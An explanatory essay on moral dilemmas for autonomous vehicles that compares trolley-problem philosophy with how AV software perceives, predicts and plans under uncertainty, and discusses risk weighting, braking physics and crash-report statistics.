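# Moral dilemmas for autonomous vehicles among many uncertain road users

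## What is a trolley-style dilemma, and what can a car know when it meets one?

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle whose software does all the driving, at least within set conditions. Robotaxis are the most familiar kind. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the company's cars had driven well over 100 million miles with no human at the wheel. An AV shares the street with other road users, meaning everyone in traffic, inside or outside a vehicle. Pedestrians and cyclists are called vulnerable road users because they have no protective shell. Almost every move the AV makes changes the danger to some of these people. Giving a cyclist more room brings the car closer to oncoming traffic, and braking hard for a pedestrian may surprise the driver behind.

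Much of the writing on AV ethics approaches such choices through the trolley problem, a puzzle from moral philosophy about a runaway vehicle that will kill somebody whichever way it goes. Philosophers disagree about how much the puzzle helps car designers. Understanding the dispute requires knowing what the original cases assume and how little of that an AV's software can rely on.

### The driver and the surgeon

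The puzzle began as an aside in an essay on abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967). Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot took it as obvious that the driver should steer towards the one. Yet most people recoil from killing a healthy person to get "spare parts" for several patients, although this too would save more lives than it took.

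In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) filled out the medical case and named it Transplant. A brilliant surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs: two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A young man with the right blood type comes in for a yearly check-up. The surgeon asks for his organs, and the man declines. Everyone Thomson asked thought it permissible for the tram driver to turn but not for the surgeon to operate.

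Foot explained the difference by distinguishing negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, from positive duties, which are duties to aid them. The tram driver will injure someone on either track, so two negative duties conflict and the driver should do the least injury possible. The surgeon would have to injure one person to aid five, and Foot held that the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to aid. Thomson replied with a case in which a passer-by finds the driver unconscious and can turn the trolley with a switch. A passer-by who does nothing lets five people die but kills nobody, yet Thomson thought that the passer-by may also turn the trolley. If so, the rule that killing one is worse than letting five die cannot fully explain the difference.

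Strictly speaking, the trolley problem is to explain why people judge two cases differently when the numbers of lives at stake are the same. In a later volume of essays, also titled *The Trolley Problem*, Lillehammer notes that the name has also come to cover a way of doing ethics in which a few people choose among a few actions whose outcomes are fixed in advance. Writers on AVs mostly use the name in this looser sense.

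Foot knew that the fixed outcomes were artificial. "In real life it would hardly ever be certain" that the man on the track would die, she wrote; with luck he could press himself against the tunnel wall and let the tram pass. She deliberately set this uncertainty aside because varying the odds would have confused her test of a single moral principle. That method is sound for her question, but it leaves open what a driver should do when the odds are most of the information available.

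### The tunnel problem and the four features of a trolley case

The best-known version for cars comes from the philosopher Jason Millar, in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). An AV carries one passenger along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. Just before the entrance, a child runs into the road, trips and falls in the middle of the lane. The car can go straight on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill the passenger. Millar mainly asked who should make the decision. He compared it to end-of-life decisions in medicine, which doctors leave to the patient, and argued that engineers have no special authority to decide for a passenger.

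Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, gives the definition that this kind of example needs. A trolley case has four features:

1. The AV must choose one of two actions.
2. It knows what the consequences of each action will be.
3. Each action spreads benefits and burdens over at least two affected parties.
4. The interests of those parties cannot all be satisfied.

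The tunnel problem has all four. So do the choices that the online Moral Machine survey gave the public and another example that Keeling discusses, in which an AV either stays on course and kills five pedestrians or swerves and kills its passenger.

In late August 2026, a two-year-old fell in a crosswalk in San Francisco as a Waymo car approached. In *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley Crosswalk*, Maxwell (2026) reports the father's account that the car stopped within 13 feet of her. Waymo says the car would not have hit her. The situation began much like Millar's, with a small child down in the path of an AV, but this car had a third option, which was to stop. Even afterwards, with the child safe, the father and Waymo disagreed about how close she had come to harm.

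### How an AV decides

What an AV "knows" is the set of estimates that its software holds at a given moment. The software builds them in a cycle.

Waymo's cars combine readings from cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, into a list of objects. They then track each object over time. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a model that uses five seconds of history, including each road user's position, heading, speed and size, together with the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights.

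From that history the software predicts where everyone may go next, but the same history can lead to several different paths. Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a car nearing a junction in a lane marked for both going straight and turning left. A single best guess would be of little use here, so a prediction model gives several possible paths with a probability for each, such as 70 per cent for going straight and 30 per cent for turning left. Baniodeh and colleagues predict eleven seconds ahead for eight road users at once.

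Next, software called the motion planner compares possible trajectories and picks one. A trajectory is a planned path with a speed at each point. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents NVIDIA's driving model, which represents a trajectory as 64 points spaced a tenth of a second apart, a little over six seconds of driving. At this stage, Waymo also uses a separate layer of onboard software to verify the trajectories its learned model has produced. The control system then turns the chosen trajectory into steering, braking and acceleration.

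The cycle runs again long before those six seconds are up. In road tests, NVIDIA's model took 99 milliseconds to get from camera images to a new plan, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 1.4 metres in that time. According to *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the research planner FrenetiX computes a new trajectory at every control cycle, even when the old one would still work. An AV therefore seldom commits the way Foot's driver does. It drives the first metre or two of a plan, then checks the road again and replans. But a car that is already too fast and too close cannot carry out a better plan even if it finds one.

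Some developers write separate programs for sensing, prediction and planning, which pass messages to one another. Others train a single neural network to go from sensor data to motion, and *Alpamayo-R1* describes the industry as moving that way. The cycle is still a fair description of the work both kinds of system have to do, though it may be hard to find where a single network estimated a pedestrian's next step.

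### Four things the car may not know

A car can be unsure where other road users are, because sensors are noisy and parked vans hide people. Its software may also misjudge what an object is and so mispredict how it will move, for example by mistaking a pedestrian for a post. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems in simulation that differed in how much of this uncertainty they passed from perception to planning. The system that passed on more of it handled complex scenes better. Some uncertainties make no practical difference, however, and *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes using simulation to test whether resolving a given one would improve the car's decision. For example, the car need not determine whether a shape behind a fence is a bin or a letterbox, but it must determine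 whether a shape at the kerb is a bin or a crouching child.

Intention uncertainty means not knowing what another road user is about to do, even with a perfect view of them. A pedestrian standing at the kerb may be waiting to cross or waiting for a friend. Traffic rules only partly narrow the possibilities because, as Madjid and colleagues point out, drivers speed, turn from the wrong lane and run red lights. Pedestrians are even less constrained, and children move differently from adults.

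**How others will react to the car.** Other road users' reactions differ from their intentions because they depend on what the AV does. Madjid and colleagues mention a driver who, after being cut off by another car, may brake suddenly or swerve into the AV's lane. If the AV is the car that cuts in, its choice of trajectory changes the probabilities on which it based that choice. Engineers call traffic reactive when the other road users, real or simulated, change their behaviour in response to the AV. The model of Baniodeh and colleagues handles this by predicting each road user's next move from everyone's moves so far, one small step at a time.

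Other road users may account for much of an AV's uncertainty. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined the 100 moments at which one driving model was most uncertain during a simulated test. In 83 of them, the car was interacting with other road users, often while changing lanes or crossing a junction. The other 17 had no visible cause. The proportion is only weak evidence because it comes from one model in a simulator and does not separate uncertainty about people's intentions from uncertainty about their reactions.

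**How badly a collision would injure them.** Planners often put harm, the severity of injury to a person, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the formula

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − cₐ)),

where the c terms are constants and Δv comes from the masses and speeds of the two parties and the angle at which they meet. The curve is S-shaped: harm stays near 0 for gentle impacts, climbs steeply, and levels off near 1. Mass matters a great deal. If Δv is the change of velocity that each party suffers, and a car of 2,000 kilograms and a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle move on together after the impact, the cyclist takes about 96 per cent of the change and the car about 4 per cent. A formula like this gives an average. Age and frailty do not enter it, and neither does the way a person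 happens to fall.

### Risk, expected utility and games

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to a given person. Suppose an AV approaches a pedestrian at the kerb, and its software estimates a 10 per cent chance that she will step out. If the car keeps its speed and she steps out, it will hit her and cause a harm of 0.6, so her risk is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. If the car brakes hard, it will not hit her, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the car behind will run into it and cause the passenger a harm of 0.1, so the passenger's risk is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005.

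Expected utility is a way to turn such figures into a choice. In the standard model, which Keeling sets out, the AV does not know which of several possible worlds is the actual one, such as one where the pedestrian steps out or one where she stays put. Each action has an outcome in each world, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how good or bad it is. For each action, one multiplies each utility by the probability of its world and adds up the results, then picks the action with the highest total. If utility is simply harm with a minus sign, keeping speed has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−0.6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.06. Braking has a utility of −0.005 whatever the pedestrian does, so it is clearly the better choice.

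If there is a 0.5 per cent chance that she steps out, keeping speed scores −0.003 and is the better option. That changes at about 0.8 per cent, although no onlooker could see the difference in probability. Both totals also leave out who bears the risk, since 0.005 counts the same whether it falls on the passenger or the pedestrian. The method doesn't require such a crude measure of utility. Keeling allows utility to reflect, for instance, whether the car killed someone or merely allowed a death.

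The calculation assumes that the pedestrian's choice doesn't depend on the car's. Often it does, and the situation is then better modeled as a game, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Suppose the car and the pedestrian can each go or wait. If both go, they collide, and if both wait, they waste time. They avoid both problems when one goes and the other waits. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. If neither chooses at random, this game has two equilibria, one in which the car goes and the pedestrian waits, and one in which the pedestrian goes and the car waits. Each does better to wait if the other is going. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur, but people settle it through eye contact, habit, the rules of priority, or putting a foot forward to see what happens.

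### A street scene

The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report to the American road-safety regulator about a crash in Miami Beach in July 2026. The Waymo car was driving slowly and giving way to a pedestrian walking along the kerb. A parked car pulled out on the far side, and the Waymo car stopped. The other driver then began a U-turn and struck an oncoming cyclist, whose bicycle shot forward into the front of the stationary Waymo car. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries.

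An imagined scene with similar road users is easier to reason about. An AV with one passenger comes up behind a cyclist on an ordinary two-way street as a car approaches in the other lane. A pedestrian, half hidden by a parked van, stands at the kerb a little beyond the cyclist. The street is just wide enough for the AV to pass between the cyclist and the oncoming car, with about two metres of free space to divide between the gaps on either side. If the pedestrian steps out, the cyclist may swerve into the AV's path.

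Only one of Keeling's four features is plainly present, namely that several people have something at stake. The AV has far more than two actions to choose from. It can pass the cyclist at a range of speeds and distances, or stay behind and decide a second later, when the oncoming car has gone and the pedestrian may have moved. The outcomes are also uncertain. The software has a range of predictions about what the pedestrian will do, a rough estimate of how the cyclist will respond to a car close behind, and an average figure for the harm a collision would do to either of them. On almost any sensible trajectory, the most likely result is that nobody gets hurt.

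The remaining feature, interests that cannot all be satisfied, is present in a weaker form. All four people can get home safely, so their interests in the outcome are compatible, but their interests in how the risk is divided are less so. Once the AV starts to pass, giving the cyclist ten more centimetres takes ten from the gap between the AV and the oncoming car, and the planner sets that gap several times a second.

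## Do trolley cases matter if the car can simply brake?

Critics of trolley cases think nearly all driving is like that street, where nobody has to get hurt. They object that trolley cases may be too rare to plan for, may leave out morally relevant facts, or may have a routine engineering answer, which is that the car should brake. Each objection needs its own test, because one can be right even if the others are wrong.

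### A truck in the wrong lane

*The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) describes what looks like a trolley case. An AV with five passengers meets a heavy truck that has left its lane and is coming straight at them. The software calculates that the crash will kill all five unless the car swerves onto the pavement, which will kill an elderly man walking there. Nyholm and Smids argue that whoever programs such a car is in a very different position from someone at a railway switch.

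The person at the switch decides alone and within seconds, whereas engineers, lawyers, manufacturers and ordinary citizens together decide how an AV will behave long before any emergency, and can consider whatever they think relevant. The car's split-second "decision" only carries out theirs. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, therefore argues that a design team, which had as much time as it wanted, can't claim the same leniency that the law gives to some extent to a driver who had no time to think.

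Trolley cases also differ from autonomous driving in how they treat responsibility. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, notes that when a student asks whether someone who diverts the trolley would go to jail, the teacher usually says to set that question aside. But companies sell autonomous vehicles and societies allow them on their roads, so nobody can ignore the question of responsibility for them.

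Unlike real crashes, trolley cases have certain outcomes, and this difference has the widest consequences. In Nyholm and Smids's truck example, the car would not know how heavy the truck's load is, whether the road is slippery, or whether the truck driver will steer back or brake half a second before the impact, which could greatly reduce its force. Nor would it know the passengers' chances, which depend on their age, health and seat belts, or whether the pedestrian will step out of the way. Many people would refuse to let the car kill the pedestrian for certain, but they may not refuse a 10 per cent chance of killing him, and Nyholm and Smids suspect that many would accept a 1 per cent chance. People never have to make that kind of judgement in a standard trolley case.

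Nyholm recalls that the transport researcher Noah Goodall published similar doubts in the same year. Goodall wanted AV ethics to turn from trolley problems to risk management. This means adding up the risks of each option and comparing the totals, as in the earlier example of the pedestrian at the kerb. The method suits the information a car has, and it works in ordinary driving as well as in emergencies. But somebody still has to decide how much each harm counts. Anyone who counts a passenger's broken leg as equal to a cyclist's takes a position on whether people who choose to travel by car should bear more of the danger.

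The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubted that an AV could be in a trolley case at all. In Keeling's summary of the argument, a car going slowly enough to make a real choice is unlikely to face a dilemma, and a car going fast enough to face one probably lacks the control to choose whom to hit. The argument is stronger on the car's physical limits than on its computing time. A car that replans every tenth of a second could still make about ten plans in the last second before a collision, but tyre grip and the remaining distance would limit where it could go. In a narrow range of cases, the car can no longer stop but can still steer a little. Himmelreich gives good reason to expect few of these cases, but does not rule them out.

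Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects to trolley cases because of how the software works. She expected AVs to use some version of a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that cannot see its whole situation. The agent holds a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world. It acts, receives new observations and a reward or penalty, updates its belief and acts again. A policy is a rule that links each belief to an action, and the best policy yields the most reward over the whole sequence, with later rewards counting somewhat less. No step in this loop corresponds to a single choice between two known outcomes.

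Roff also asks how anyone would teach such a system to handle trolley cases. Someone would first have to specify the right outcome, which philosophers do not agree on, and the system would then have to go through the cases hundreds or thousands of times in training. She calls the framing a "red herring" that distracts from other choices, such as which objectives engineers reward and how they weigh them against each other.

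Those choices bring part of the trolley problem back, however. Suppose that engineers give every collision with a person the same cost and never discuss trolley cases. If the car then has a person in each of its possible paths, the costs and probabilities will still favour one path, and the car will take it. A policy assigns an action to every situation, including those nobody thought about. Roff has a strong case against programming a special answer for dilemmas, but she has not shown that engineers can choose the costs without thinking about conflicts between people.

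### What imagined cases might still teach

Keeling accepts much of this criticism and defends trolley cases anyway. He sorts the objections into four arguments and replies to each.

Keeling first answers the objection that trolley cases will not happen by describing one that might. A bus swerves into the AV's lane on a two-lane bridge, and the AV must hit either the bus or the side of the bridge. He then argues that trolley cases could be useful even if no AV ever meets one, and compares them to the ideal gas law. That law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, quantity and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, yet the law describes many real gases well. Keeling thinks trolley cases can similarly show how one feature of an act affects whether the act is permissible.

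Keeling applies this to the claim by de Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. If only harm counted, the surgeon in Transplant would be right to operate. In Keeling's traffic example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An AV could brake and let the motorcycle kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the crowd. Keeling presumes that the AV is permitted to brake. If so, the amount of harm is not all that matters, and it may also matter whether a car does harm or merely allows it. De Freitas and colleagues had complained that trolley cases will not make cars any safer, which Keeling says is "like criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver".

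The comparison with physics overstates how useful the trolley case is. Chemists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal gas law and say at what pressures the law stops being useful. There is no similar way to measure how far a verdict about the skidding motorcyclist departs from the right verdict about a cyclist who may or may not swerve. The reply does show, more modestly, that a case need not happen to refute a general rule. If a rule would require the car to ram the motorcyclist, that counts against it even if no motorcyclist ever skids that way, because the same rule would govern every ordinary trip.

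Another objection is that trolley cases leave out morally important facts, such as who caused the danger and what a manufacturer owes to its passengers. Keeling replies that an imagined case need not include everything, because if letting someone die matters morally, it still matters when other considerations are present. But this does not follow when the considerations interact. Nyholm reports that Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm, a leading writer on the trolley problem, both point out that the people in the standard cases are all equally innocent. In traffic, they note, one person's recklessness often creates the danger, and it may then be fair for that person to bear more of the risk. A principle that philosophers worked out for innocent people may have less weight, or none, when one party caused the danger by, for example, running a red light.

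Keeling concedes most to critics on whether a car could ever choose its actions by treating a crash as a trolley case. Some philosophers have designed what he calls collision optimisation algorithms, which take the facts of a crash and return the permissible actions. Leben's algorithm, for example, compares everyone's chance of survival under each action and picks the action that gives the worst-placed person the best chance. Such an algorithm needs data on how many people are involved and how likely each is to survive, which a real car often lacks. It also consists of explicit rules, whereas developers increasingly train neural networks that contain none. Keeling considers the objection decisive against this use of trolley cases.

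The use of trolley cases that Keeling defends depends on a distinction in utilitarian ethics between a decision procedure and a criterion of rightness. A decision procedure is a method for making choices, while a criterion of rightness is what makes a choice right, whether or not anyone has it in mind at the time. Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm is the kind of criterion Keeling means. It permits killing one person when that death is part of the same event that saves the others, as when a bystander turns the trolley. It forbids killing someone merely as a means of saving the others, as when a man is pushed off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley.

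Engineers could consult that principle when they decide, for example, whether a planner may ever use another car as a buffer to lose speed. The car's code would not need to contain the principle. Much of the difficulty lies in turning it into a term in a cost function, a training example or a test, a task Keeling leaves to engineers, philosophers and others working together.

Himmelreich also argued that trolley cases address the wrong question, because people disagree deeply about morality and society therefore needs a political compromise rather than a philosopher's verdict. Keeling agrees that the rules for AVs must win broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough. Social choice theory studies ways to combine many people's preferences into one collective ranking, which depends only on those preferences. If AV ethics were purely a problem of this kind, a grossly unjust rule would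 be correct if it ranked first. Keeling adds that the laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral argument and the public accepts them. That comparison is weak, because almost everybody agrees about theft, while the hard cases for AVs divide people. Moral arguments should inform the political debate but cannot replace it.

Nyholm has softened his position since 2016. He now thinks the comparison with trolley cases is almost bound to be useful. It is directly useful if the old cases raise an issue that matters for AVs, and indirectly useful if finding the differences clarifies what AV ethics has to cover. But many bad analogies would also be indirectly useful in this sense. According to Nyholm, Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White offer a more specific benefit. They draw on early papers by Foot and Thomson to distinguish people already involved in a dangerous situation from people the car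 would have to bring into it.

### Two worlds and one pedestrian

Keeling answers the objection from uncertainty with the expected-utility model. If the pedestrian may step out or stay put, and the car can carry on or swerve, there are four possible outcomes, and each needs a utility. Keeling thinks trolley cases can help to decide these utilities, because deciding how to value each outcome means treating it as known. The car's sensors and prediction software then provide the probabilities, which Keeling calls credences, that determine how much weight each outcome gets.

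Some invented figures show how the two parts work together. Suppose that carrying on does the pedestrian a harm of 0.6 if she steps out and otherwise harms nobody, while swerving into a row of bollards does the passenger a harm of 0.1 whether or not she steps out. If p is the software's estimate of the probability that she steps out, carrying on has an expected utility of −0.6p and swerving has one of −0.1, so swerving is better once p is above about 17 per cent. Now suppose that reflection on trolley cases persuades the designers to count harm to bystanders such as the pedestrian double. Carrying on then has an expected utility of −1.2p, and the threshold for swerving falls to about 8 per cent.

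The model can also handle the judgements that Nyholm and Smids thought different in kind. Someone who considers it ten times as bad for the car to kill the pedestrian as for a passenger to die would refuse to kill the pedestrian for certain to save five passengers, since ten is more than five. But if swerving had only a 10 per cent chance of killing him, its expected harm would fall to one, and the same person would accept it. Only someone who gives the pedestrian's death infinite weight would reject even a one in a billion chance of killing him, and that person could not let the car drive at all.

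Davnall nevertheless rejects the separation. The philosopher Derek Parfit had proposed that we first ask which acts would be wrong if we knew all the relevant facts, and only then ask how to act when we do not know them, which he considered a less fundamental question. Davnall replies with an example from the legal scholar Barbara Fried, in which a city considers building a sports stadium. Any large construction project carries a small risk that somebody will die. The hard question for the city is how much to spend on safety, and this question makes no sense without the risk. Leaving out the probabilities misrepresents the decision as trading a few lives for entertainment.

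How much this damages Keeling's position depends on what counts as an outcome. He defines outcomes broadly enough to include facts about what kind of act somebody performed. "The car exposed a child to a needless risk and missed her" could then be an outcome with its own utility, and the model would still work. But every result in a trolley case is certain, so nobody can learn from such cases how bad a needless near miss is. Trolley cases could therefore supply only some of the values the model needs. Robinson, Sun and colleagues try a combination of this kind in *Modelling Ethical Algorithms in Autonomous Vehicles Using Crash Data*, applying ethical theories together with crash data to three modelled scenarios as a proof of principle.

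Another of Davnall's reasons for keeping risk and outcome together is that facts about risk can make a dilemma disappear. Two outcomes may look equally bad when both are certain, but the choice becomes much easier if one action leads to a limited and fairly predictable harm and the other could have almost any result.

### Why a car should usually brake in a straight line

In 2016 Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Google's X project, said of trolley dilemmas that "the answer is almost always 'slam on the brakes'". Davnall quotes this remark and sets out to justify it, using the case of a well-maintained AV that detects it is about to crash. The AV can either brake in a straight line or swerve while braking. Either choice ends in a collision, but with different objects, neither of which is a vehicle on the road. Davnall concludes that the car should brake in a straight line whatever the objects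 are.

Most of the danger comes from the car's own motion, so the first aim is to slow down. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a steady rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with braking of 8 m/s², that is about 12 metres. If a person steps out at a distance d of 10 metres, the car cannot stop in time and hits them at √(v² − 2ad), or about 21 km/h. By then the brakes have removed about 83 per cent of the car's kinetic energy. Davnall cites research by Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander, who found that a pedestrian's risk of death at an impact speed of 50 km/h is more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h.

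At this distance, if the AV takes a tenth of a second to respond, the impact speed rises from 21 to about 27 km/h. A human driver who took a full second to respond would hit the person at 50 km/h, before braking.

Steering leaves a car less grip for braking. Where a rolling tyre touches the road, the rubber is momentarily still, so static friction holds it. Static friction is stronger than the friction of a sliding tyre, but it has a limit, and Davnall treats braking and steering as sharing that limit. If the two together demand too much, the tyre slides. The car then slows less effectively, other people cannot tell where it is going, and it may spin. A spinning car may be hit on its side, where it protects its occupants poorly. Davnall quotes figures from D. C. Richards showing that, in impacts at 30 mph, 3 per cent of drivers die in frontal crashes and 25 per cent die when something strikes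 their side of the car. At 40 mph the figures are 17 and 85 per cent.

In the stopping example, the car could also swerve while braking. Braking and steering forces act at right angles, so they combine like the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. A car that uses 6 of its 8 m/s² for braking still has about 5.3 for steering. If it could respond instantly, it would move about two metres to the side by the time it drew level with the person, enough to miss them, while still travelling at about 35 km/h. The car would hit nobody if that space were empty, but if another pedestrian were standing there, it would hit them at about 35 km/h instead of hitting the first person at 21 km/h.

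The physics alone therefore does not prove that braking in a straight line is always best. Davnall's general case assumes that the swerve also ends in a collision. Where the verge is empty, the argument for braking straight depends on the car's uncertainty about its surroundings. To swerve safely, the car would need to establish that the road surface grips evenly, that the verge hides no bump or ditch, and that the pedestrian will not jump the same way. In a town, it would also need to establish that nobody is about to step out from behind a parked van. Braking in a straight line requires far less information, and other road users expect it.

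Missing information also undermines many of the comparisons that trolley cases invite. Sensors cannot detect whether a pedestrian is drunk or has a criminal record. To find out, every AV would have to constantly collect personal data about everyone nearby, which Davnall regards as a massive breach of privacy. Differences in the number of people are harder to dismiss. Davnall points out that one person may be standing behind another, that a crowd of athletic young adults may suffer less than a single frail person, and that frightened children may scatter into the path of the swerve. These are good reasons to distrust a count of three against two, but they are weaker when the difference is very large, because a car can distinguish a school class from a single adult without an exact count.

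The braking rule also places the danger on whoever is in front of the car. That may be fair, since the rule is the same no matter who they are, and human drivers learn to follow it too. But it is still a moral choice about whom the car should endanger.

### With a truck close behind

Davnall claims to have solved the problem only for a single vehicle, and the last section of the paper is much more tentative about cases with several vehicles. If the truck that Nyholm and Smids imagined is coming head-on, even a complete stop would do little to reduce the force of the impact. When the truck is far enough away and the kerb is low, the safest course may be to mount the pavement and then brake. When the truck is weaving and the street is crowded, there may be nowhere safe to go. Davnall argues that hard braking is at least unlikely to make things worse, because the truck has further to travel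 before it hits the car, its driver gets more time to correct, and a slower car can turn more sharply.

The exception is when a vehicle is close behind. Davnall imagines a tarpaulin blowing into the road in front of an AV while a large truck is tailgating it. Judged by outcomes, the car should not brake so hard that the truck hits it. But a car that brakes less for objects it classes as harmless will sometimes misclassify them, and Davnall leans towards caution about whatever is ahead. Davnall also notes that the boot gives passengers some protection from a rear collision, and that the law generally blames the driver who followed too closely. The force of the collision also tends to be small, because both vehicles were moving at about the same speed when the braking began.

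The last of these points depends on how quickly the driver behind reacts. Suppose an AV is driving at 50 km/h with a truck 8 metres behind it at the same speed. The truck driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². The table compares a hard stop with a gentler one for an obstacle in the road 10 metres ahead.

| AV's braking | Speed at which the AV hits the thing ahead | Speed of the truck relative to the AV when it hits |
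|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 21 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 4 m/s² | 38 km/h | 7 km/h |

The gentler stop is clearly better if the object ahead is a tarpaulin. If it is a child, gentle braking nearly doubles the speed at which the car hits her, while hard braking puts the passengers at risk of a serious rear-end collision. Most people would probably still want the car to brake hard, since the passengers have seat belts, head restraints and a steel shell. That is a judgement about how to divide risk, which a rule against swerving does not include. The car may also have to choose how hard to brake before its software has reliably identified the shape as a child or a tarpaulin.

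### How often does a crash offer a choice of victim?

The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) calls the combination of circumstances needed for a trolley case "vanishingly unlikely" and says such collisions never appear in the news or in court decisions. It asserts this without a count. Absence from the news is also weak evidence that such cases are rare, because reporters seldom work out whom else a car might have hit.

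The nearest thing to a count comes from California, where companies must report any collision on a public road that causes damage, injury or death. In *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract information from 970 of these reports, dated October 2014 to March 2026. In 266 of them, or 27.4 per cent, another vehicle had run into the back of a stopped AV. These crashes involved no choice by the AV about whom to hit, so at least a quarter of the total were nothing like trolley cases. Another 180 were conflicts at intersections, and 156 involved changing lanes or merging. Only 17, or 1.75 per cent, were classified as interactions with vulnerable road users.

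For the rest, the reports don't give enough information to work out whether the car could have stopped or what it would have hit by swerving. About three-quarters of them omit the AV's speed, and about as many omit its lane. The companies wrote the reports themselves, and Alam and colleagues had to class 212 of the crashes as "other or ambiguous". The reports also leave out dilemmas that ended in a near miss. Planning for forced choices would still make sense even if they were very rare. If one arose every ten million miles on average, cars that had together driven a hundred million miles would have faced about ten.

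Davnall's main argument for the braking rule covers only cases without a second vehicle, but the other party was a vehicle in 901 of the 970 reports, or about 93 per cent. The most common crash in the reports involves a vehicle behind the AV, and Davnall is least confident in an emergency stop in that situation. Hard braking didn't necessarily cause those crashes, since some of the AVs may have stopped gently or already been stationary for a while. The reports also leave out straight stops that prevented a crash.

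### A second earlier

Nyholm recounts how the novelist Dorothy Allison responded to a puzzle about a lifeboat that can reach either five people or one. She refused to choose and asked why nobody had provided more lifeboats. The philosopher Allen Wood thinks this is a sensible response to many trolley cases too, because the real moral question is how anyone let the situation arise.

The arithmetic supports Wood in the case of the person who steps out 10 metres ahead. At 42 km/h, an AV that responds in a tenth of a second and brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 9.7 metres. Driving at 42 instead of 50 km/h past a hundred metres of parked vans adds about 1.4 seconds to the trip. Davnall similarly recommends lower speeds where lanes are narrow or corners are sharp. Slowing gradually before reaching the vans also reduces the threat from a truck close behind, because the AV is less likely to need an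 emergency stop.

Having more time also gives the car more ways to favour one person over another. In the street scene, the AV behind the cyclist is not about to hit anybody, and an emergency stop would only create a new danger. It can hang back, which makes the cyclist safer but delays the passenger and may tempt an impatient driver behind to overtake them both. Keeling notes that Himmelreich, like Nyholm and Smids, looks for the moral problems of AVs in normal driving of this sort. One such problem is how hard to brake before a crossing when a pedestrian might step into the road.

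The car cannot solve that problem just by slowing down until no risk remains. To stop for someone who steps out 5 metres ahead, it would have to drive at no more than about 29 km/h, and to stop for someone hidden behind the nearest van, it would have to drive very slowly. How much it should slow down depends on how likely it is that someone is there and about to step out.

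## How can a car choose without knowing what others will do?

No sensor can measure whether a pedestrian will step out, so the car's planning software works from an estimate that changes as the person moves. Engineers broadly agree on how to form the estimate, but they disagree about whether a car should weigh unlikely behaviour by its probability, prepare for all of it or ignore some of it. A person who behaves in an unlikely way may get hurt because of the engineers' choice.

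### Several futures for one pedestrian

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use a common form of prediction. For each moment in the next few seconds, their software estimates a road user's most likely position and how far the true position may lie from it in each direction. On a map, each prediction looks like a cloud that is densest in the middle. If a pedestrian may either wait or cross, two sets of clouds are needed, one for waiting and one for crossing, because a single cloud would be centred a step or so into the road, where she is unlikely to stop.

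A car can use clues from the place and the person to judge which future is more likely. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, review models that assume anyone stepping into a road is heading for the point directly opposite. Other models use a person's appearance and movement, as seen by a camera. For example, someone in a suit is more likely to be walking to an office building, and someone running may have a train to catch.

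The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the model that Roff expected AVs to use, has a formula for updating such estimates. If b(s) is the current belief in a state s, and the sensors return observation o after the car takes action a, the new belief in a state s′ is

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

T is the probability that the world moves from s to s′ when the car takes action a, so the sum projects the old belief forward in time. O is the probability of getting the observation if s′ is the true state. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the software rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

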